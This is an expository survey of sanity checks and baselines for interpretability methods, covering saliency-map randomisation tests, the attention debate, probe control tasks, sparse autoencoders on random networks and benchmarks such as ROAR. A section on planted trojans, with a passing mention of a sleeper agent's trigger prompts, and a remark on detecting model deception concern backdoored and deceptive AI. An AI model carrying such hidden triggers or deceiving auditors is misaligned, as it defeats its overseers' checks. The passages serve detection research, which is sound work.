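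In another task, Yona and Greenfeld placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of classes. The Guided Backprop map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while the map for a random network highlighted both pictures. Plain gradients also gave good maps on these tasks, so they saw no reason in the sanity checks to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backprop.

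Their evidence is example images rather than average scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on what the model learned. Even if the bone X-ray map is correct, these examples don't make it more useful for debugging.

The label test has a similar problem. A network that memorises random labels for MNIST still has to respond to the digits, because nothing else in the images distinguishes one image from another.

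### Noise and intact layers

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that randomisation tests disagreed sharply with another common kind of test. The researchers blurred the patches that each map scored highest and measured how much the network's prediction weakened. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, although they had done worse than these methods on the randomisation test.

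One reason is that SSIM rewards noise. For two patches *A* and *B*, it includes the factor

(2σ*_AB* + *C*) / (σ*_A*² + σ*_B*² + *C*),

where σ*_AB* is their covariance, σ*_A*² and σ*_B*² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If a method simply returns random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. The test would then find almost no similarity between the maps and give the method an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they did so well.

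The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights. A faithful map should therefore give the grass a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of inputs to a neuron is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the weights are random, the weaker group contributes more than the stronger one in only about 3% of the cases where the stronger group's contribution is positive.

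Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. Because the model had changed only a little, a completely different saliency map would have misrepresented it.

They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but that researchers shouldn't use it to rank the methods that pass. Several of them helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result. They also admit that blurring creates unnatural images. Their point about intact layers explains why maps might change only partly, but not why Guided Backprop's maps stayed the same after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation might account for that.

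### Revised versions of the test

Two of the same critics helped develop replacements. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) first tried to remove the advantage of noisy maps by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. They also randomised the network from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse, while Guided Backprop's score hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only a small part of the gap.

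Their other version doesn't measure similarity. It calculates

(ξ(*ê*) − ξ(*e*)) / ξ(*e*),

where *e* is the original map, *ê* is the map after full randomisation, and ξ is the entropy of the scores in a map, a measure of how disordered they are. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to produce a more disordered map for a random network, which gives a positive result. Pure noise is equally disordered before and after, so it scores about zero. They compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best. This version has its own questionable premise, since a random network that responds mainly to edges might have a tidy and correct map.

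Researchers still use the original test, and its result can still depend on the choice of measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that one map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after randomisation, which would count as a clear failure by that measure. The highest-scoring tenth of the patches, however, overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative scores can have a high cosine similarity even if they highlight different places.

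*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports the same conflict for LIME and Kernel SHAP. Their maps kept an edge-direction similarity of about 0.86, but their rank correlation was low. Both methods divide the input image into regions and score each region as a whole, so the boundaries stay in place even when the scores change.

*FedXCrop* (2026), on detecting crop diseases, uses the test to qualify its finding that SmoothGrad pointed to leaf lesions better than Grad-CAM. After the final classifier was randomized, SmoothGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM, and it therefore advises caution about SmoothGrad's higher localization score. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 once earlier layers were randomized too. Binder and colleagues' argument about intact layers would predict this pattern, so calling it a partial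 failure may be too harsh.

### What a pass shows

Passing a sanity check shows that a method's maps depended on the model's weights or the training labels in the cases tested. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, calls sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

It is easy to invent a bad method that passes the weight randomization test. Suppose a program computes the gradient map and turns it upside down, so that it highlights the wrong pixels. When the weights are randomized, its maps change exactly as much as the gradient maps do, as measured by rank correlation, so it passes whenever gradients pass.

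Passing the sanity checks also doesn't show that a method gives the user the information they need. Plain gradients pass the checks but violate the sensitivity axiom, while integrated gradients satisfies the axiom but has mixed results on the checks. In 2018, someone choosing between the two methods by axioms could easily have chosen differently from someone using sanity checks.

A failure is more informative than a pass if the correct explanation should have changed and the measure would have detected the change. The method is then unsuitable for finding out what the model learned, though Adebayo and colleagues say it might still reveal something about the architecture. They described their paper as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Other researchers have since applied the same logic to sparse autoencoders by training them on random networks.

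### Input invariance

A sanity check can also change something that should make no difference. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) proposed an axiom called input invariance. If a transformation of the input leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, it should leave the explanation unchanged too. Julius Adebayo and Been Kim, who co-wrote this paper, later co-wrote the randomisation study.

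For the model *f*(*x*) = 3*x* at *x* = 1, gradient × input gives a score of 3. If someone shifts the scale so that every input is recorded as one unit lower, the same input becomes *x* = 0, and the model becomes *f*(*x*) = 3*x* + 3 to compensate. The output and the gradient are both still 3, but gradient × input now gives 0.

Kindermans and colleagues tested saliency methods on two versions of a digit classifier, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other using values from −1 to 0. Gradients and Guided Backprop gave identical maps for both versions, while gradient × input did not. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the reference was a black image, but not when it was a vector of zeros, because zero represents black on one scale and white on the other.

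They then added a faint pattern to every image and adjusted the network to cancel it out, so the predictions stayed the same. They chose the pattern to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the gradient × input map for one of the digits. The cat also appeared in the integrated gradients maps with either reference.

Whether this counts against integrated gradients depends on how the researcher treats the reference. If they add the pattern to the reference as well, the difference between input and reference stays the same, as do the gradients along the line between them, so the scores don't change. The axiom of invariance to units, which integrated gradients satisfies, relies on this kind of adjustment, because someone who converts a temperature to Fahrenheit must also convert the reference temperature. The cat example shows what can go wrong when people change how they prepare the data but keep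 a conventional reference. Kindermans and colleagues note that a person would spot a cat in a map of a digit but might miss a similar distortion in audio or text.

Neither the shift check nor the weight test can replace the other. Guided Backprop passes the shift check but fails the weight test. An edge detector would also pass the shift check if the shift were uniform, because darkening every pixel by the same amount doesn't move any edges.

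### The attention debate

Researchers in natural language processing had a similar argument about attention, in which critics of a sanity check responded with their own checks. An attention mechanism gives each word a weight αₜ, with the weights summing to 1, and outputs the weighted average Σαₜhₜ, where hₜ is the model's internal representation at that word. People often displayed the weights as a heat map and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction.

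Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explained a model's predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on classification, question answering and inference between sentences. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

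They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the model's own but barely changed the output. For one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction. This can happen because each *hₜ* in a recurrent network may carry information from the whole text. In the extreme case where all the *hₜ* are identical, every set of weights gives the same average. In some cases, however, changing the weights did tend to change the prediction, such as when a model had correctly found signs of diabetes in a patient's record.

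In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also hadn't measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random seeds and found that on some diabetes records the weights already varied a lot.

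Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. On two news datasets the models did almost as well as before. Since the models barely needed learned attention there, those datasets are a poor test of whether attention explains predictions. They then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but on most datasets the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search without affecting the predictions.

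To test whether these alternative weights were as meaningful as the originals, they gave both to a simple model that considered each word without its context. The table shows the model's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on two of the four datasets.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
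| original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than the alternatives on three of the datasets and equally on the fourth, about anaemia. The diabetes comparison is slightly unfair because the model trained to attend differently had become worse at the task, though the one for film reviews had not. So the original attention weights contained useful information about which words matter, even though other weights could produce the same predictions.

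These checks test different claims. Jain and Wallace's search is evidence against treating attention as the only explanation of a prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that it should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". Wiegreffe and Pinter's own test shows that the attention weights contain useful information, but not that the original model used the highlighted words the way a reader would suppose. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that a prediction might have several plausible explanations. As with the many circuits that compute XOR, alternative explanations are a serious problem only for someone who needs to know how the model actually reached its prediction.

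The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same adversarial training to question answering and sentence inference, but it did not produce substantially different attention. More recent work on language models tends to treat attention as a clue that needs other evidence. For example, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. The share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when models used it and 0.012 when they avoided it. The paper cautions that attention weights indicate how a model routes information, not directly whether the model uses that information.

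## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders and probes

Probes and SAEs have their own trained weights, so a good score can come from the model under study, the data or the tool itself. To separate these sources, researchers replace one of them with a random version and measure how far the score falls.

### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. With enough training data, a powerful probe can learn any task if the activations still identify the words, whether or not the model represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang therefore designed a control task that ELMo could not have learned. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might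 always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

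The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the 1,000-unit probe learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to limit probes, did not help on this task.

Selectivity also changed the result of a comparison with a null model, in which accuracy alone suggested that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. On random tags, the probe scored about 76% with the untrained network and 65% with the second layer. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must be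 using something else that ELMo learned.

A selective probe can also miss information. Hewitt and Liang's other task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on this task, compared with 89.0% for a simpler bilinear probe, but it scored 93.0% on the control task. Its 3.3-point lead over the bilinear probe might come from memorisation or from syntactic information that the bilinear probe can't extract.

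Other researchers accepted the need for controls but criticised this control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used a random model's activations. This means it depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by how compactly they can encode the labels, so they don't need to be tuned for selectivity. Control tasks are still used, however. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tagging in the same way.

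### SAEs trained on random transformers

SAEs learn without labels, so there are no labels to randomise. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model instead, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of them:

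- every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the vectors that represent each token as it enters the model);
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model, but with fresh noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token appears.

The last version is a control that should score at chance. The same word enters the model as a different vector each time, so the activations no longer carry consistent information about the text.

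Heap and colleagues scored each SAE on a sample of 100 dictionary entries. A language model described each entry based on texts that strongly activated it, then used the description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in other examples activated the entry. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations followed a broadly similar pattern. The gap in interpretability scores between trained and randomised versions was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

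The entries differed, though. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one entry responded to the word "papers" in texts about abrasive papers, written assignments and vehicle documents. A description that names the word predicts such an entry's activity well, even though the texts have little else in common. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, but entries in randomised models kept responding to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had entries that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

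Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not prove that an SAE has found something the model learned, though their result does not imply that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models. They recommend routine comparisons with random models and better measures of how abstract the entries are.

### Why random networks have features

A simple calculation shows how a random network can contain features that an SAE can find. Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of a few active features and the columns of *D* are their directions. If a random layer multiplies the input by a matrix *W*, the result is

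*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

Multiplying by *W* changes the directions but not the list *z*. Whenever the word "papers" adds the direction *d* to the input, it adds *Wd* to the output, so an SAE can learn to detect *Wd*.

Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so this argument is only approximate for them. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks and found signs that the structure persisted. The networks also seemed to make their outputs sparser, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues do not claim to know which effect matters more in the random transformers.

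On either account, the SAE may be describing the random network correctly. Yona and Greenfeld made a similar objection to the saliency tests, where a random network and a trained one could both respond to the digit in an image. The mistake is to credit training with a feature that was already in the text. A safety auditor could make this mistake with an entry labelled "deception". An entry that responds to the word "deceive" could score as well as one that responds when the model is deceiving someone, but only the second would help the auditor catch the deception.

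Some readers took the result as evidence against SAEs in general. The LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* called it "dead salmon news", a reference to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. According to one reply, interpretability researchers on Twitter considered the results valid but attributed them partly to the automatic scoring procedure.

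### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines which dictionary entries are active, and its decoder stores a direction for each entry. They trained three restricted versions:

- frozen decoder: the directions stay random, and the encoder learns;
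- frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, and the activation thresholds and directions learn;
- soft-frozen decoder: each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, and the encoder learns freely.

If the usual metrics measure learned features, fully trained SAEs should easily beat all three baselines. The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In the final abstract, frozen SAEs score 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained ones. The scores are 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing tests how well the single best entry predicts a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the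 same.

These scores come from more than one frozen SAE. The table gives results for BatchTopK, a popular design, with an average of 160 active entries.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

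The headline score for editing comes from the soft-frozen version, and the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder. Neither version matches the trained SAE on both tasks. Korznikov and colleagues also drew the frozen decoder's directions in this table from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's real activations, so the directions are not completely random.

They repeated the comparison on another layer of Gemma and on a Llama model. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so the cases without a significant difference are weak evidence that the scores are equal. It is fairer to say that the baselines come close to trained SAEs than that they match them, but even close scores are a problem for the metrics. Guessing scores 0.5 on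 sparse probing, so the frozen decoder kept about 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

Another problem with the editing score is that an edit with no effect can score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others. On Llama, a frozen-decoder SAE that explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

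### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover known features from artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries.

When every feature was equally common, three of four leading designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active entries for every input, recovered 99.9%.

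In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. The preprint's headline figure was about 9%, and the final abstract specifies that the low figures apply to three of the four designs.

The percentages for this version give equal weight to a feature that appears three times in a million samples and one that appears 60,000 times. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. In this distribution, the most common 7–9% of features account for roughly 50–59% of all feature activity, so the SAEs learned more than 9% of what was in the data. But this hardly helps someone looking for a rare feature, such as a hidden trigger, and it doesn't explain why the SAEs failed when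 all features were equally common.

### A weak metric or an empty method?

People use these experiments to support two different conclusions. The weaker one is that the metric can't show that an SAE has learned the model's features, because a null model gets nearly the same score. The stronger one is that SAEs find nothing real in the model. Korznikov and colleagues claim only the weaker one and call their findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

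The case against the metrics is strong and has independent support. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features. Almost all exceeded 99% accuracy on a version of sparse probing, although the average cosine similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test can't distinguish a good SAE from a mediocre one. On another common metric, which measures how well an SAE can remove a spurious correlation, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the trained ones.

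The claim that SAEs are empty assumes that the metrics would have clearly separated trained SAEs from frozen ones if the trained SAEs had learned something real. If the metrics are too weak to detect real features, they can't establish that there are none. The comparison with frozen SAEs therefore can't equally support the conclusions that SAEs are empty and that the metrics are weak.

The frozen baselines are also still partly trained. Sparse probing and automatic interpretability depend on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder version has a fully trained encoder, so a good score on either metric is unsurprising. The frozen-encoder version is a better null model for these metrics, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its entries scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. Even this version receives activations from a trained language model, so its random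 weights can pick up information that the model learned.

The soft-frozen decoder has considerable freedom too. If *r* is an entry's random starting direction, the constraint allows the entry to move to

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*,

where *u* is any direction at right angles to *r*. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size. Training can choose *u* to point towards a useful feature and raise the similarity to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any entry being able to match a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but that calculation concerns an exact match. When they raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows an overlap of about 0.3 with a feature, probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

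The artificial data are a more direct test of whether SAEs find real features, because the right answer is known, but real features may not resemble artificial ones. Korznikov and colleagues made their artificial features independent of one another and argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. Yet TopK's advantage disappeared on Gemma, where its frozen versions again stayed close to the trained one. They attribute TopK's earlier success to the simplified set-up. Since that success didn't carry over to a language model, failure on the artificial data may not carry over either.

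In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer more realistic data, with correlations and hierarchies among its 16,384 features. A "golden retriever" feature, for example, might be active only when the "dog" feature is. They describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when the features really are directions is unlikely to work on a language model. None of the SAE designs they tested recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general features before specific ones, did best. Korznikov and colleagues used the same data with their own settings and a different measure of recovery, and found that TopK did best and Matryoshka worst. Such tests can reveal failures, but the size of a failure depends heavily on the set-up.

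Other comparisons count against the claim that SAEs learn nothing meaningful. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE entries to match corresponding items in areas such as formal mathematics and knowledge graphs. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size and sparsity made the results significantly worse in 16 of 17 comparisons. The random encoder also did worse than using the model's activations directly.

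Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several SAEs on the same layer of an image model, starting each from different random weights. Li paired entries from different SAEs by the similarity of their directions, removed each entry's contribution, and compared the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when one SAE had a random decoder.

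The 0% result for random dictionaries is weaker evidence than it looks, because two removals that agree this closely at the edited layer must have directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.87, and a random dictionary would almost never contain a direction that close. The stronger evidence is that independently trained SAEs often found entries with nearly the same effect, so those entries are not accidents of one training run. But Li did not randomise the image model, so the shared entries could still reflect structure in the images that a random network would preserve.

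### Testing on new cases

Causal methods can also find structure in random networks, as Sutter and colleagues showed with non-linear maps. Christopher Potts, who helped develop distributed alignment search (DAS), accepts that this is a serious risk. A large network has so many possible directions that a powerful method will almost certainly find some that fit nearly any target. He replies that the structure DAS finds in random networks does not generalise meaningfully to new cases, so researchers should test their solutions on cases they did not use to find them. Sutter and colleagues' poor results on unfamiliar names partly support him.

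Potts acknowledges limits to this defence. Researchers who train on every relevant case have no new ones left for testing. He also thinks that asking for generalisation is not enough to answer the theorem about arbitrarily complicated maps.

The defence needs adapting for SAEs. The "papers" entry in the untrained Pythia model would probably respond to that word in any new text, so it would pass an ordinary test on unseen examples. A harder test would separate the word from the concept, for instance by including texts that discuss documents without using "papers" and texts about sandpaper that use it.

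## Benchmarks as a test of methods

An SAE entry that passed even this harder test might still be no more useful than a simpler tool, and benchmarks can test for this. When a method loses to a simple baseline on a benchmark, the argument for dropping it is roughly that the task measures what users need and the researchers ran every method at its best.

Four well-known benchmarks have produced losses of this kind. In each case critics, or the designers themselves, have questioned part of the argument.

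### Removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to fix the deletion test's problem with unfamiliar images. They used an interpretability method to score the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring ones with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the method has found the pixels that matter, the new network should be much less accurate.

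When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore occurred because the images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

They compared 18 methods on three sets of photographs. The table shows some of the ImageNet results, where lower accuracy indicates a better method. The first two rows are simple baselines that don't use the model. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance.

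| How pixels were chosen | Accuracy after removing the top 90% |
|---|---|
| at random | 63.5% |
| edge detector | 65.9% |
| gradient | 66.8% |
| integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

Three popular methods did worse than picking pixels at random. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor ROAR result for integrated gradients. It concludes that the field needs benchmarks because a method can satisfy the axioms and still fail to highlight the pixels that contribute most.

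The test probably did not run these methods at their best, though. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, so pixels with strongly negative scores were among the last removed, even though the network responds to them. When they squared the scores first, which ranks pixels by the size of their scores regardless of sign, all three methods slightly outperformed random selection.

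A more basic problem is that the method explained the original network, but accuracy is measured on a retrained one. In the earlier example, a model reads only *x*₁, and *x*₂ is a copy of *x*₁. A model retrained without *x*₁ can read *x*₂ instead, so a method that correctly credited *x*₁ would score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they measured accuracy at several levels of removal, hoping to see a sharp drop once the last copy was gone.

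Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a way to improve ROAR scores without learning anything about the model, which is to blur the maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. In symbols,

*I*(*Z*; *Ã* | *X*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *A* | *X*),

where *A* is the original map, *Ã* is the blurred one, *X* is the image, *Z* stands for the model and the attribution method, and *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Yet blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

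Their smallest example shows how this is possible. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the colour of the first. An attribution method highlights the first pixel for one model and the second for another. Replacing its maps with a fixed map that highlights the first pixel improves the ROAR score, because removing that pixel always removes all information about the label. But the fixed map is the same for every model, so it reveals nothing about any of them. ROAR measures where the data hold information about the label, and a particular model may use other parts of the input.

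The shape of the removed area matters too. On photographs of birds, a network retrained without half the pixels, chosen at random, reached 71% accuracy, while one retrained without a random rectangle of the same area reached 28%. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing scattered pixels loses less of it than removing one large block. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. The shape of their maps may therefore partly explain these two methods' large lead.

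A different bias could lower the scores of good maps. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If a method removed exactly the pixels showing a bird, the network might learn to recognise the bird from the shape of the hole.

### Finding a planted bug

These difficulties arise because nobody knows which pixels the network used. Researchers can get around this by building a known answer into the network. Economists gained a known answer in 1986, when Robert LaLonde compared their methods with a randomised experiment. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted bugs called trojans in image classifiers, training them to make a specific mistake whenever a certain trigger appeared. For example, a smiley-face sticker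 made one network label nearly any picture a bullfrog.

One benchmark tested 16 attribution methods on images with stickers, measuring the correlation between each method's attribution map and a mask that is 1 on the sticker and 0 elsewhere. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat an edge detector. Five others, including plain gradients and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The remaining ten, including integrated gradients, did not.

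The team also scored the maps by their average absolute difference from the mask. On this measure, all but one of the methods almost always did worse than a blank map. Casper warned that a poor score does not make a map uninformative, because a map can alert a person to the sticker without covering it exactly.

Some arithmetic supports the warning. A sticker 64 pixels wide covers about 8% of an image 224 pixels wide, so a blank map has an average error of about 0.08. A map that scores 1 everywhere on the sticker and 0.1 everywhere else has an average error of about 0.09. It does worse than the blank map, even though anyone looking at it would spot the sticker and its correlation with the mask is a perfect 1. Whether a method does worse than a simple baseline can therefore depend on the choice of score. Casper also noted that the blank map should be easy to beat, since a method could do so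 by highlighting a single pixel of the sticker and nothing else.

The test also made the task easier for attribution methods by supplying images that contained the trigger. Attribution cannot find the bug without such images, and someone who already has them can find it by comparing outputs, as with the sleeper agent's dated prompts.

For this reason, the main experiment tested tools that create images from scratch to provoke a given output. Casper and colleagues showed the resulting images to 1,000 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time, and no single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time. Two of the best performers were new tools that the team developed.

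Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly a failure on their benchmark counts against a tool, since they used only 12 trojans and a multiple-choice format. They add that trojans are probably easier to find than natural bugs, because networks learn the planted associations strongly. If so, the failures are more serious, since a tool that misses an easy bug is unlikely to find a hard one.

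### Do SAEs improve probes?

Researchers already use probes to look for safety-relevant information in language models, so probing is a natural way to test whether SAEs are useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if SAE entries correspond to concepts, a probe that reads a few well-chosen entries should need less data than one that reads raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, and trained both kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B.

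Anyone who trains many SAE probes and reports the best test score will find some that do well by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues compared two toolkits. One contained five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and the other added SAE probes to those five. For each task, they picked the method in each toolkit that did best on validation data, then measured how well it did on separate test data.

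With plenty of training data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team then tried conditions that should favour SAEs, such as having as few as two training examples or very few examples of one class, but the SAE probes still didn't improve results on average. When the team flipped some training labels, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression, and when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, they often did worse.

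One SAE entry failed on translated texts because it detected the English words "living room" rather than the idea of a living room. It scored 0.99 at telling whether an English text contained the phrase, where guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its score dropped to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such an advantage can arise. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text won on 2.2% of datasets. When the probes could use the highest activation of each entry anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%, but the baselines still read only the last token. Once the baselines could also use the whole text effectively, as a fair comparison requires, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

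Predicting labels may also be a poor test of SAEs, since much of their appeal is that they can find things nobody thought to look for. In one task, probes had to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. One of the best SAE features for this task responded mainly to punctuation, and the researchers then discovered that the AI texts in the dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. When they ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation. The flaw could therefore have been found without the SAE, but the researchers made this comparison after they knew what to look for, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed it.

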